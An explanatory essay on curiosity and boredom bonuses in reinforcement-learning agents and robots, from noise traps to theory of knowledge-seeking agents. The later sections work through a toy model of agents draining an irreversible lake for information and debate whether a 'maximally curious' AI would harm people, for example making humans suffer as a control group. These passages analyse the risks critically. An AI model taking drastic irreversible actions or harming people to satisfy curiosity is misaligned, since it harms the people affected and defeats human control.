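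An agent gains little from returning to a place if it can't remember what it found there. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, from August 2026, reports tests of two episodic bonuses on agents with five kinds of neural memory and on an agent without memory. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. Without a bonus, the agents with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test runs. One of the bonuses raised the success rate to 63% for the best kind of memory but only to 17% or 18% for two older kinds. The success rate of the agent without memory fell from 6% to almost zero.

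The researchers then gave the agents a small penalty for each wrong step. Every agent without a bonus stopped looking for the path and moved only among squares it already knew to be safe, although finding the path would still have earned far more reward. Both bonuses got the agents with memory exploring again, even though one was only about a third as large as the penalty. But when the task already guided the agents by rewarding each step forward along the path, the bonus given at every step made agents with four of the five kinds of memory perform worse.

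### Six kinds of curiosity in the same worlds

Most of these experiments compare two or three bonuses in a few games. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six bonuses in many randomly generated worlds, most with 100 states arranged in rooms and corridors. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, and others had a room where actions had random results. Each agent built a model of its world and used it to plan, and received no external reward.

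In worlds that contained both kinds of room, the agents' long-term behaviour depended strongly on the bonus:

- Agents seeking surprise spent much of their time in the random room, where the surprise never ran out.
- Agents seeking information gain explored widely at first and then drifted towards random behaviour as their bonus disappeared.
- Agents seeking novelty kept circulating and visited all the states about equally often.

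At first, the surprise-seekers discovered new states quickly and built accurate models. They settled in the random room only after they had learned enough about the rest of the environment, so a short test could miss the problem. Surprise and information gain were also correlated at 0.87 or more when the researchers calculated both along the path of an agent that moved at random. It may be hard to distinguish the two in experiments on people or animals unless the experiments continue until learning is nearly complete.

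The information-gain agents come closest to being able to turn off their curiosity, but they did not stop moving. Once every action was worth nothing, they chose at random, and random movement in these worlds tends to end in the sink room. When a reward appeared without warning after 2,000 steps, novelty-seekers generally found it fastest. Information gain worked better if the reward was there from the start, or if the researchers told the agent where the late reward was. Losing interest in a world that seems fully known is therefore a disadvantage if the world can still change.

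An equal mixture of novelty and information gain performed close to the best single bonus across 135 types of world. Gruaz and colleagues caution that the best strategy could differ for people, who, unlike the simulated agents, lack perfect memory and can't plan efficiently in complex surroundings.

### Open-ended worlds and language models

These simulations are strong evidence about incentives. If the same agent in the same game stops exploring only after the experimenters add random repeats, the cause must be the interaction between the bonus and the randomness. The simulations are weaker evidence about open-ended worlds, where new things never run out. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, the game returns the agent to the start whenever it loses, and its designers placed most of the novelty where it would lead players forward. In an open-ended world, a persistent bonus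 could lead an agent to one discovery after another, or to the easiest source of novelty to reach, such as a wall that changes colour. Henaff and colleagues expect that large, changing games such as NetHack and Minecraft will require both lifelong and episodic exploration, but leave open how best to combine them.

A novelty bonus would raise similar problems in language models trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for solving a maths problem and a bonus of 0.1 for an answer unlike its earlier ones. If the program treats every new wording as a new answer, a correct solution in unusual words earns 1.1, and the model can keep collecting the extra 0.1 by rephrasing. If the program compares only the final results, a repeated correct answer earns 1 and a new wrong one earns 0.1. The bonus would then matter mainly on problems the model cannot yet solve, where it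 would encourage the model to try different answers. It would not run out there either, because the number of wrong answers is unlimited. Lowering the bonus weight during training would limit both effects, but it could also end the search before the model found a solution. None of the experiments above trained a language model, so they do not show how large these effects would be in practice.

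## Robots and agents built to lose interest

Programs that get "bored" are much older than the Atari experiments. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early design in which a controller chooses actions and a model predicts their results. The controller received a prediction-error bonus, so it got "bored" with whatever the model had learned to predict and moved on. But Schmidhuber saw that in a partly random world, the controller would end up concentrating on whatever stayed unpredictable.

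Schmidhuber's improved design adds a third part, which learns how large the model's errors usually are in each situation. The controller now receives a reward when the model becomes more reliable, not when it is wrong.

Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time. The best forecast is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The early design would give a reward of 0.5 forever. In the improved design, the third part soon learns to predict an error of 0.5, and once that prediction stops changing, the reward is zero. If the lamp always comes on, the improved design gives a reward only while the predicted error is falling from 0.5 to 0.

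The improved design was tested in a simulated world with 100 states, where only some reactions were random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon found the states where its predictions could improve and concentrated on them. This is consistent with the design rejecting noise, but it was compared only with random exploration and not with the early design, so some of the advantage may have come from leaving states the agent had already learned.

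### Robots that habituate

A robot can lose interest without predicting anything. *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a filter for a mobile robot with 16 sonar sensors. The filter learns which sonar readings are normal in the robot's surroundings and flags those that do not fit.

The filter groups similar readings together and gives each group a response that weakens with repetition. The strength of the response, y, follows an equation from a model of habituation that J. C. Stanley published in 1976:

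τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y₀ is the response to something new, and S is the strength of the stimulus, which is zero when the stimulus is absent. The first term on the right raises the response back towards y₀, at a rate that depends on α, and S lowers it. A larger τ makes both changes slower.

Suppose y₀ and α are both 1, S is 0.9 and τ is 10 steps. On the first step, the response changes by (0 − 0.9)/10 = −0.09, from 1 to 0.91. On the second, it changes by (0.09 − 0.9)/10 = −0.081, to about 0.83. The table continues the calculation for 50 steps and then shows the response after the stimulus is removed.

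| Steps | Response with the stimulus present | Response after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This is local satiation with recovery, much like a rat's renewed interest in a maze arm after a break. In *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000), the same researchers used habituation to make a robot turn towards the most novel stimulus around it. *A Real–Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot* (2000) describes a version of the detector that can forget, so its response to rarely seen stimuli recovers over time.

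The equation does not account for whether a stimulus is predictable. As with a count bonus, static loses its novelty only if the filter groups its patterns together. Recovery also prevents global satiation, because a robot in a sealed room would eventually regain interest in every wall. That could help a robot that patrols a building, since it would keep checking places that might have changed.

### Choosing activities by learning progress

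A physical robot that seeks prediction errors can get stuck on outcomes it can't learn to predict. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of such a robot discovering that it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of physics, but predicting it would require exact knowledge of the wall and the robot's body. The robot might therefore keep crashing, which would teach it nothing and could be dangerous.

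Rewarding a fall in prediction error avoids this problem, but the robot has to compare errors from the same activity. Suppose its average error is 0.8 when gripping a toy and 0.3 when watching a moving object. If it compares only its most recent errors, switching from gripping to watching looks like progress of 0.5, although it has learned nothing. A good session of gripping practice might reduce the error by only 0.02. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such comparisons make a robot's behaviour unstable.

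Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity compares prediction errors only between similar situations. Swarthmore College's *Self-Motivated Robot Learning* (2007), a set of course notes, explains that the robot's memory is made up of regions, each with its own predictor for a different part of what the robot can sense and do. The robot can therefore compare its gripping errors with earlier gripping errors, and favour the activity where its predictions are improving fastest.

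Oudeyer and colleagues tested the method with a robot on a baby's play mat, among objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing, although nobody had programmed this sequence.

The same rule makes the robot lose interest both in a toy it has mastered and in a wall where the bounces never become predictable, so the robot does not need to distinguish the two cases.

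### Giving boredom its own place in the program

Other researchers have made boredom a separate part of the design. In *An Emergent Framework for Self-Motivation in Developmental Robotics*, Marshall, Blank and Meeden describe a robot controller with two competing pressures, one to predict its surroundings accurately and one to seek novelty. The robot would favour staring at a blank wall if it sought only accuracy, and watching random static if it sought only novelty. The subtitle of another of their papers, *Robot Self-Motivation* (2004), describes the problem as balancing "boredom" and "confusion".

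In *The Benefits of Boredom*, Bolland and Emami combined a temporary loss of interest in recently seen things with a preference for familiar ones. They wanted to correct two faults in novelty-seeking robots, which are drawn to chaotic or unlearnable tasks and stay with one thing until all its novelty has gone. Temporary boredom should make a robot move on sooner, and a preference for the familiar should draw it away from chaos, which never becomes familiar. They report that experiments with an AIBO robot dog showed the approach's potential.

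Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, use a threshold, η, which they treat as synonymous with boredom. Their agent has separate drives for reward and information, and a simple rule decides between them:

seek reward if last reward ≥ last information value − η; otherwise explore

The information value of an observation depends on how much it changes the agent's memory. Peterson and Verstynen measured this value as information gain in their main simulations.

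The threshold η can end exploration even when information gain never reaches zero, as with the box that prints noisy numbers. An agent with no other reward would stop pressing the button after 13 numbers if η were 0.05 bits, and after 143 if η were 0.005 bits. If the information gain from every source eventually falls below η, the agent reaches global satiation, where it stops exploring and only seeks reward.

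η determines how little information the agent will tolerate, so an agent with a high η loses interest sooner. It is closer to boredom proneness in a person than to the feeling of boredom, since it does not rise during a dull task and fall during an interesting one.

The agent's reaction to noise depends on how it measures information. If it uses information gain, it would lose interest in static. But an agent that memorised every frame would change its memory each time, so its information value might never fall below the threshold η. Peterson and Verstynen assume that the value of a repeated observation will eventually fall below η, but endless static keeps producing new ones.

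In simulated choices between slot machines, their agent earned as much as agents with other exploration methods, and sometimes more. Its advantage was clearest when the best machine's payouts fell during the first 20 turns and then recovered. Other methods did little better than chance in that case, presumably because they gave up on the machine after its poor start. Peterson and Verstynen say they can't yet calculate the best boredom threshold for a given environment, so the programmer must choose it. The agent's experience then determines when it reaches that threshold.

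### An agent rewarded for becoming bored

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, present the most detailed attempt to turn boredom into an algorithm. Their agent has two models of what will happen next:

- The forward model knows the agent's current situation and the action it has chosen.
- The meta-model knows only the situation, so it has to predict what usually happens there.

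The algorithm measures the gap between the two predictions. Yu and colleagues equate boredom with the shrinking of this gap and reward the agent for how much the gap shrinks.

Suppose a corridor leads left to a red room and right to a blue one, and the forward model already predicts the room from the turn with certainty. At first, the meta-model gives each room a probability of 50%. When the agent turns left, the gap between the two models is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. After several left turns, the meta-model gives the red room a probability of 90%, and the gap falls to about 0.15 bits. The agent has received a total reward of about 0.85 and can gain at most 0.15 more by continuing to turn left. But the gap for a right turn has grown to log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, so the agent can now gain much more by turning right.

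As the agent loses interest in one direction, the other therefore becomes more attractive. Dember's rats similarly preferred the arm that no longer matched what they had seen. But the agent receives a reward for becoming bored, and Yu and colleagues explain that it plans to visit places where it will get bored more quickly. People generally find boredom unpleasant and do not seek out situations in order to get bored quickly.

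Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated landscape where one point pulled the agent in and others pushed it away. The agent explored for 30,000 steps, then spent another 30,000 learning from what it had recorded. They ran each of six variants 128 times and compared how accurately the forward model predicted movements throughout the landscape.

| Variant | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
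| Model trained on evenly spaced data, with no exploration | 0.84% |
| Boredom algorithm | 1.24% |
| Reward for the forward model's learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards drawn at random from the boredom agent's records | 1.30% |
| Rewards drawn at random from a bell curve | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.15% |

The boredom algorithm did slightly better than its closest rivals, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance given the large number of runs. Agents that received the boredom agent's rewards at random did almost as well, even though those rewards were unrelated to what they had just done. Agents that acted at random mostly got stuck near the point that pulled them in, and even agents with rewards drawn from a bell curve had only about a fourteenth of their error. Most of the improvement over random actions therefore did not depend on boredom.

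The landscape also contained no randomness, so the experiment can't show noise rejection. It can show local satiation, because the agent moved on from places it had learned about.

The design might reject noise in principle. If a television shows static whatever the agent does, both models should eventually predict that any pattern is equally likely, so the gap between their predictions would be zero, and so would the reward. However, the models assume that outcomes follow a bell curve, and Yu and colleagues used only the average predicted outcome when they trained the forward model, so it is hard to know how the algorithm would respond to static without testing it. It would also be slow with detailed images, because doubling the number of measurements that describe the world makes the main calculation take about eight times as long.

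### Subtracting the noise

Later designs tackle noise directly. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network to predict both the next observation and how random it will be. They subtract the predicted randomness from the prediction error:

bonus = squared error − η × predicted noise variance

In this formula, η is the weight on the noise estimate and has nothing to do with Peterson and Verstynen's threshold.

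The expected squared error at the box with a noise variance of 1 is 1.01 after 99 numbers. With η set to 1, the bonus is 0.01 if the agent estimates the variance correctly. If it estimates the variance at 0.8, the bonus is 0.21 and never falls below 0.2, so the agent always stays slightly interested in the noise.

Increasing η can make an agent avoid noise. With η at 2 and a correct estimate, the bonus for noise is 1.01 − 2, or −0.99, while a fully predictable wall gives a bonus of 0, so the agent would rather look at the wall. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used this weight for Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders and allowed negative bonuses. This is one of the few designs in which a source with nothing to learn can become unpleasant, in the limited sense that it lowers the agent's reward. It would not make the agent leave the blank wall, which many people would also find boring.

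The researchers tested the method in small mazes where one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer places when this action was available, while an agent using noise subtraction was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action displayed random photographs. Noise subtraction then did better than random network distillation and Pathak's method, which both did better without the photographs.

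They also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks. An agent trained with Pathak's method and no reward for points learned to keep leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. The banks moved to random places each time, and the agent couldn't predict when the dynamite would explode. It scored well because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it explored less and less of the maze. Adding noise subtraction made the agent explore more and score less, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

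The method relies on the agent's own estimate of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that this estimate may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where exploration matters most. If the network mistakes a difficult pattern for noise, the bonus disappears before the agent has learned the pattern.

They also suggest that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may signal how much randomness an animal expects. To test this, they propose putting mice in a virtual corridor with two reward zones, one that always moves the mouse to the same place and one that moves it somewhere random. If acetylcholine signals irreducible randomness, it should stay high in the random zone after the mouse has learned how both zones work. If it signals a lack of knowledge, it should fall in both.

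### Measuring improvement under noise

Hou and colleagues designed a version of the learning-progress bonus called Learning Progress Monitoring. In a simple test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for both sequences faded to zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, the bonuses took about 400 steps to fade and differed in the meantime, so an agent would have temporarily preferred one kind of sequence over the other.

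Hou and colleagues also used a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and see random values instead.

| Method | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Drop |
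|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Similarity-based episodic bonus | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Metric-based episodic bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Pathak's method | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

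Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the six other methods explored more without noise. With noise, its lead over model disagreement was smaller than the typical variation between its own runs, and each method was run only five times. The evidence that it resists noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explores best.

Noise subtraction did much worse here than in its designers' experiments. The tasks were different, and researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Model disagreement lost a third of its coverage, although in theory it should ignore noise. The models' predictions may take a long time to converge when observations are random.

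In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, an agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited more positions than agents using any competing method when one wall showed random pixels or when an action brought up random photographs. Without this noise, it visited about as many as an agent using the similarity-based episodic bonus.

The agent's behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge is the most informative about global satiation. The bonus gradually faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply around 20 million steps, when the agent reached a new area. The loss of interest was therefore reversible, but the agent first had to find that area while the bonus was low.

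### Curiosity that ends with an answer

All of these designs reward an agent for being in a particular kind of situation, at least until the reward fades. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* that curiosity about a question works differently. Someone who sees part of a word on a mug turns the mug around instead of continuing to look at the same side, and once they have read the word, they have no reason to turn it again.

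One agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever it reaches the centre, the program picks a random target near the top and gives the agent a temporary set of values that leads it straight there. When the agent arrives, the program erases those values, so the agent has no lasting reason to return to the target.

A separate, permanent set of values records where curiosity tends to begin. The learning rule for a square is:

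change ∝ reward + γ × value of next square − (value of this square + temporary value of this square)

The temporary values are zero or negative. Suppose the reward and all the permanent values are 0, and the temporary value of the centre is −4. The right-hand side is then 0 + 0 − (0 − 4) = 4, so the permanent value of the centre rises even without a reward.

Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the centre acquired the highest value and the targets little. The agent moved more and more directly to the centre, where it became curious, then went to the new target that would satisfy its curiosity and returned to the centre to become curious again. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* compares this to finishing a novel and returning to the bookshop for a different one.

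An answer immediately ends a person's curiosity about one question, but this effect is narrower than that of local satiation usually is, because the person may not have had enough of the topic. "Five Properties" distinguishes the two effects and notes that few experiments have tested whether curiosity ends with the answer. In one that did, people who saw a blurred picture reported more curiosity if the experimenters did not then show them the clear version.

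Ady and colleagues programmed both the place that triggered the agent's curiosity and the possible targets, so the agent did not have to work out what it didn't know or where to find the answer. The prototype also has no way to give up on a question that has no answer. A more complete version could have the opposite problem with static. It could ask what the next frame would look like, get the answer when that frame appeared, and then ask about the one after that.

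### What each design switches off

The designs differ most in how they handle noise and in whether they can stop exploring altogether. Some entries below are inferred from how a design works, because its creators did not test every case.

| Design | Local satiation | Noise rejection | Global satiation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's reward for errors | Where the agent can learn to predict | No | Only without randomness | Gets stuck on noise |
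| Schmidhuber's reward for improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the model stops improving | May abandon hard material |
| Habituating filter | Yes, with recovery | Only if it groups noisy readings together | No | Keeps rechecking what it knows |
| Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity | Yes | Yes | Yes, once no activity brings progress | May overlook slow progress |
| Peterson and Verstynen's threshold | Yes | Depends on how it measures information | Yes | Someone has to choose the threshold |
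| Yu and colleagues' boredom algorithm | Yes | Untested | Unclear | Slow with detailed observations |
| Noise subtraction | Yes | Yes, if the noise estimate is right | In a learnable world | May mistake difficult patterns for noise |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it finds something new | Explored less than several rivals without noise |
| Ady and colleagues' agent | Yes, for each answered question | No | No | Needs to be told what to ask |

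An agent that quickly gives up on noise may also give up on tasks that take a long time to learn. Suppose a robot's average error at a task falls by 0.001 per attempt, while individual errors typically vary by 0.2. If the robot compares its last 15 attempts with the 15 before, the expected improvement is 0.015, but chance typically changes the difference by about 0.07, so the task looks much like noise. If it compares 200 attempts with the previous 200, the expected improvement is 0.2 and the chance variation is only 0.02, so the progress is obvious. But the robot would then need 400 attempts to judge every task, including the random ones.

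People face a similar choice, since someone who gives up on every instrument after a week without progress will never learn the violin. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot could return to a hard activity after mastering easier ones, but only if it occasionally retried it, and it has no incentive to do that when its progress is zero.

An agent that has lost interest may also be slow to find later changes, such as the reward that appeared late in Gruaz and colleagues' simulated worlds. Letting interest recover helps, but rechecking takes more time in larger worlds. Suppose checking a room takes one step and the agent's interest in each room recovers enough for a new visit every 100 steps. Checking ten rooms would then take a tenth of the agent's time, and checking a hundred would take all of it.

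## Whether an agent that gets bored still seeks drastic novelty

Losing interest in one source of novelty does not give an agent a reason to stop looking for others. If boredom only redirects its exploration, the agent could use up everything that is safe to explore, and then only large or irreversible changes would still teach it much.

The worry that a bored agent will seek drastic novelty assumes that drastic acts are informative, which they are not always. An agent that knows what fire does to paper would learn very little by burning down a library. But a cautious agent puts off dangerous things, so they should make up a growing share of what it has not tried. This may be why Burda and colleagues' Atari agents kept returning to dangerous objects.

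### Five ponds and a lake

Suppose an agent studies pond life. It can dip a net into any of five ponds. The first visit to each pond yields 4 bits of information, and each later visit to that pond yields half as much as the one before. The agent can also drain a nearby lake to see what lives at the bottom. This would yield 8 bits, but nobody could restore the lake afterwards.

An agent that always takes the most informative step drains the lake first, because 8 is more than 4.

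Suppose a second agent is content with 1 bit per step and prefers the ponds whenever they provide it. Each pond meets this target for three visits, so the agent spends 15 steps at the ponds and collects 35 bits. On the 16th step, no pond offers more than 0.5 bits, so the agent drains the lake, a drastic act that its modest target only delayed.

Several changes to the example would alter the outcome:

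| Change | Always takes the most informative step | Content with 1 bit per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drains the lake on step 1 | Drains it on step 16 |
| Ponds recover fully after 12 steps | Step 1 | Never |
| Target falls to 0.5 bits | Not applicable | Step 21 |
| Target halves every five steps from step 16 | Not applicable | Never |
| Draining the lake costs 5 bits | Step 6 | Step 16 |
| Draining the lake costs more than 8 bits | Never | Never |
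| Resting is acceptable when the ponds fall short | Not applicable | Never |

Each pond gets the twelve steps it needs to recover because the agent can visit each of the other four three times before returning. But this depends on the agent's speed. If it worked ten times as fast and the ponds recovered no faster, each pond would need 120 of its steps, and the agent would run out on step 16 as before. So surroundings that change fast enough to keep a person interested might not do the same for a much faster program.

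A penalty stops the agent from draining the lake only if it exceeds the information the agent would gain by doing so. Draining this lake yields 8 bits, so a 5-bit penalty still leaves a gain of 3, which is more than a second visit to any pond would give. A 9-bit penalty would protect this lake but not one that yields 12 bits. Someone also has to identify the irreversible acts in advance, which is harder when there is more than one.

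The agent that rests is globally satiated, and the agent whose target keeps falling is approaching that state. Neither is bored in the ordinary sense. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, which rewards an agent for becoming bored, has no built-in resting point, so it might favour the lake if the lake offered the most boredom to gain.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

The theory of reinforcement learning includes agents whose only goal is to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two kinds. Laurent Orseau introduced the entropy-seeking agent in 2011, and Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced the information-seeking agent in 2013. Both start with a probability for every environment they consider possible and update those probabilities as they observe:

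entropy-seeking value = expected value of −log₂(probability the agent had given to what it observes)

information-seeking value = expected information gain about which environment the agent is in

The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents assign the same values in a deterministic environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both eventually act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. In a random environment, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent and an agent with a prediction-error bonus, but not the information-seeking agent.

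Ignoring noise could make an agent more likely to act drastically. If the agent that was satisfied with 1 bit per step counted surprise as information, it could toss a coin forever and leave the lake alone. An agent that counts only information gain doesn't have that harmless option. Getting stuck in front of a noisy TV is a failure of exploration, but it also keeps an agent from doing something more dangerous.

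Knowledge-seeking agents do not have to balance learning against another reward, so their goal gives them no reason to protect the lake for its own sake. They might still postpone draining it, but only for as long as waiting helped them learn more. Suppose draining the lake also ruined the ponds, and the agent had only ten steps. Its best plan would be to visit the ponds nine times, for 28 bits, and drain the lake on the last step, for a total of 36. Ten pond visits would yield only 30.

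### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result about agents that also seek reward. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore only has to do as well as any agent could in the trap.

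Cohen and colleagues show that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has pressed a button a thousand times with no good result. In one possible environment, the 1,001st press brings the maximum reward forever. That environment looks exactly like the real one until the agent presses again, so an agent that gave up on the button would not be optimal there.

If one of the things it can try has a chance of destroying it, the agent will eventually be unlucky. For a danger with a probability of at least ε per attempt:

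probability of surviving n attempts ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunities disappear. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunities left incapacitated, because an agent that can do much in the real world can normally also destroy itself. Under the theorem, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

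The proof relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the real environment offers no way to keep earning close to the maximum reward forever. It also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Unlike an Atari game, the environment does not restart after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

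The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, which could be long after people have stopped using it. It also doesn't apply to every curious or bored agent. The agent that is content with 1 bit per step doesn't try to be optimal in every possible environment, and it would leave the lake alone forever if the ponds recovered quickly enough. The agent in the theorem is destroyed because it never permanently gives up on any possibility, however often that possibility has led to poor results.

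An agent that explores only to earn more reward can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 forever after, but there is an even chance that the moment never comes. The agent gives each step's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's.

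At the start, trying the second action once and returning to the first if that fails is worth 0.5875 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that this action will never give one rises to 102/103. Trying it again is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. The agent might miss a reward of 1 forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable given the danger of trying everything.

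The paper also proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, so its exploration is about as safe as the mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The paper argues that a mentor might avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even without recognising the danger.

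### Why a limit on information does not make exploration safe

A limit on the total information an agent can gain does not guarantee that its curiosity will run out before the agent does much harm. BayesExp and Inq, two agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, explore to gain information and have only a finite amount to gain. They explore less and less often but never stop for good, just as an agent that explored only on steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would explore infinitely often. The theorem therefore applies to both, and the conclusion holds for them even without the No Heaven Assumption.

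An agent that does stop can still do something irreversible first. If the yield of each pond keeps halving, the five ponds contain 40 bits in total, and draining the lake adds 8. As long as draining the lake leaves the ponds intact, the agent can collect nearly all 48 bits in any order, so it can't increase its total by leaving the lake until last.

An agent with any preference for earlier information drains the lake first. With a discount factor of 0.9, draining the lake and then visiting a fresh pond is worth 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 11.6, while the reverse order is worth 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2.

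If draining the lake would ruin the ponds, the agent has a reason to wait. Each step of delay loses it a tenth of the lake's 8 bits, or 0.8 bits, so it keeps visiting the ponds as long as they yield more than that. It drains the lake after 15 visits, the same number as the agent that was content with 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses only 0.08 bits per step by waiting, but it still drains the lake after 30 visits.

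Some exploration also requires giving something up. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with two unknown bits, where the agent's first action reveals one and makes it impossible ever to learn the other. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss gains no more information than always choosing the first. No exploration score can remove this conflict, although a score can favour one compromise over another. If one action also did lasting damage, it would still gain 1 bit of information, the same as the harmless one.

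### Boredom as something people value

Boredom may or may not help an agent explore, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that it is part of what makes human life worth living. He listed it with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities, and argued that losing any one of them would remove most of the value of the future.

In Yudkowsky's ideal of boredom, people would not get bored with breathing, which is repetitive but supports everything else they do, or with thinking, which leaves room for endless variety. They would get bored with things in between, such as playing the same level of a video game forever. Changing the colour of a few pixels would not make the level interesting again, because novelty requires something new to learn. This ideal includes noise rejection, but Yudkowsky suspected that people's actual boredom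 depends on cruder signals, such as repetition and how surprising things look.

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent agent need not have anything like boredom. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better methods at first, but the search would bring smaller and smaller improvements. It would then keep using the best method it knew, with no drawback as far as that goal was concerned. Like the simplified AIXI, it would explore only as long as exploring helped.

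Yudkowsky's claim is about people's desire for variety even when they have nothing to search for. One could object that something like boredom should be common among intelligent agents because any efficient searcher avoids looking in the same place twice, but that is only a reason to avoid repetition during a search.

Readers of the essay questioned whether most people want as much novelty as Yudkowsky thought. One said that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who play the same racing game thousands of times with those who need a new adventure game. A third said that interest regenerates, so people may be able to enjoy strawberries every six months indefinitely. These are casual observations, but if they are right, many people are more like an agent whose interest in familiar things recovers than one that needs drastic novelty.

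Yudkowsky also gives boredom a limited role, treating a steady trickle of novelty as one value among others and listing sympathy separately. An agent with boredom but no sympathy would not object to getting its novelty in ways that harm others.

### Would a maximally curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has proposed relying on curiosity to make AI safe. When he launched xAI in 2023, he planned to build a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

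Musk defended the idea again in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He said eliminating people would free up resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots and would destroy all the information associated with humanity. He described this as a matter of probability, not a guarantee, and did not expect people to stay in control of something far more intelligent than they are.

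The blogger Scott Alexander had already replied to the original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also learn from simulated people with fewer resources than from real ones. Fortune (2023) made a similar point by recalling a short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them for entertainment.

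Alexander also argued that the AI would eventually lose interest in people. Once it had learned a great deal about human flourishing, it would want to study something else. This is the drastic-novelty argument applied to humanity. Alexander also considered the opposite failure, in which the AI's curiosity about noise never fades. If the AI measured interest by complexity, it might replace people with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions.

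Musk's best reply is that humanity is a renewable source of information, because people keep inventing things, and next century there will be something to learn about them that nobody could learn today. In the pond example, however, renewal protects the pond only from an agent that is content with a certain amount of information, while an agent that always takes the most informative step drains it immediately. A "maximally" curious AI sounds more like the agent that drains the pond, so the proposal is weaker than it would be for a moderately curious AI.

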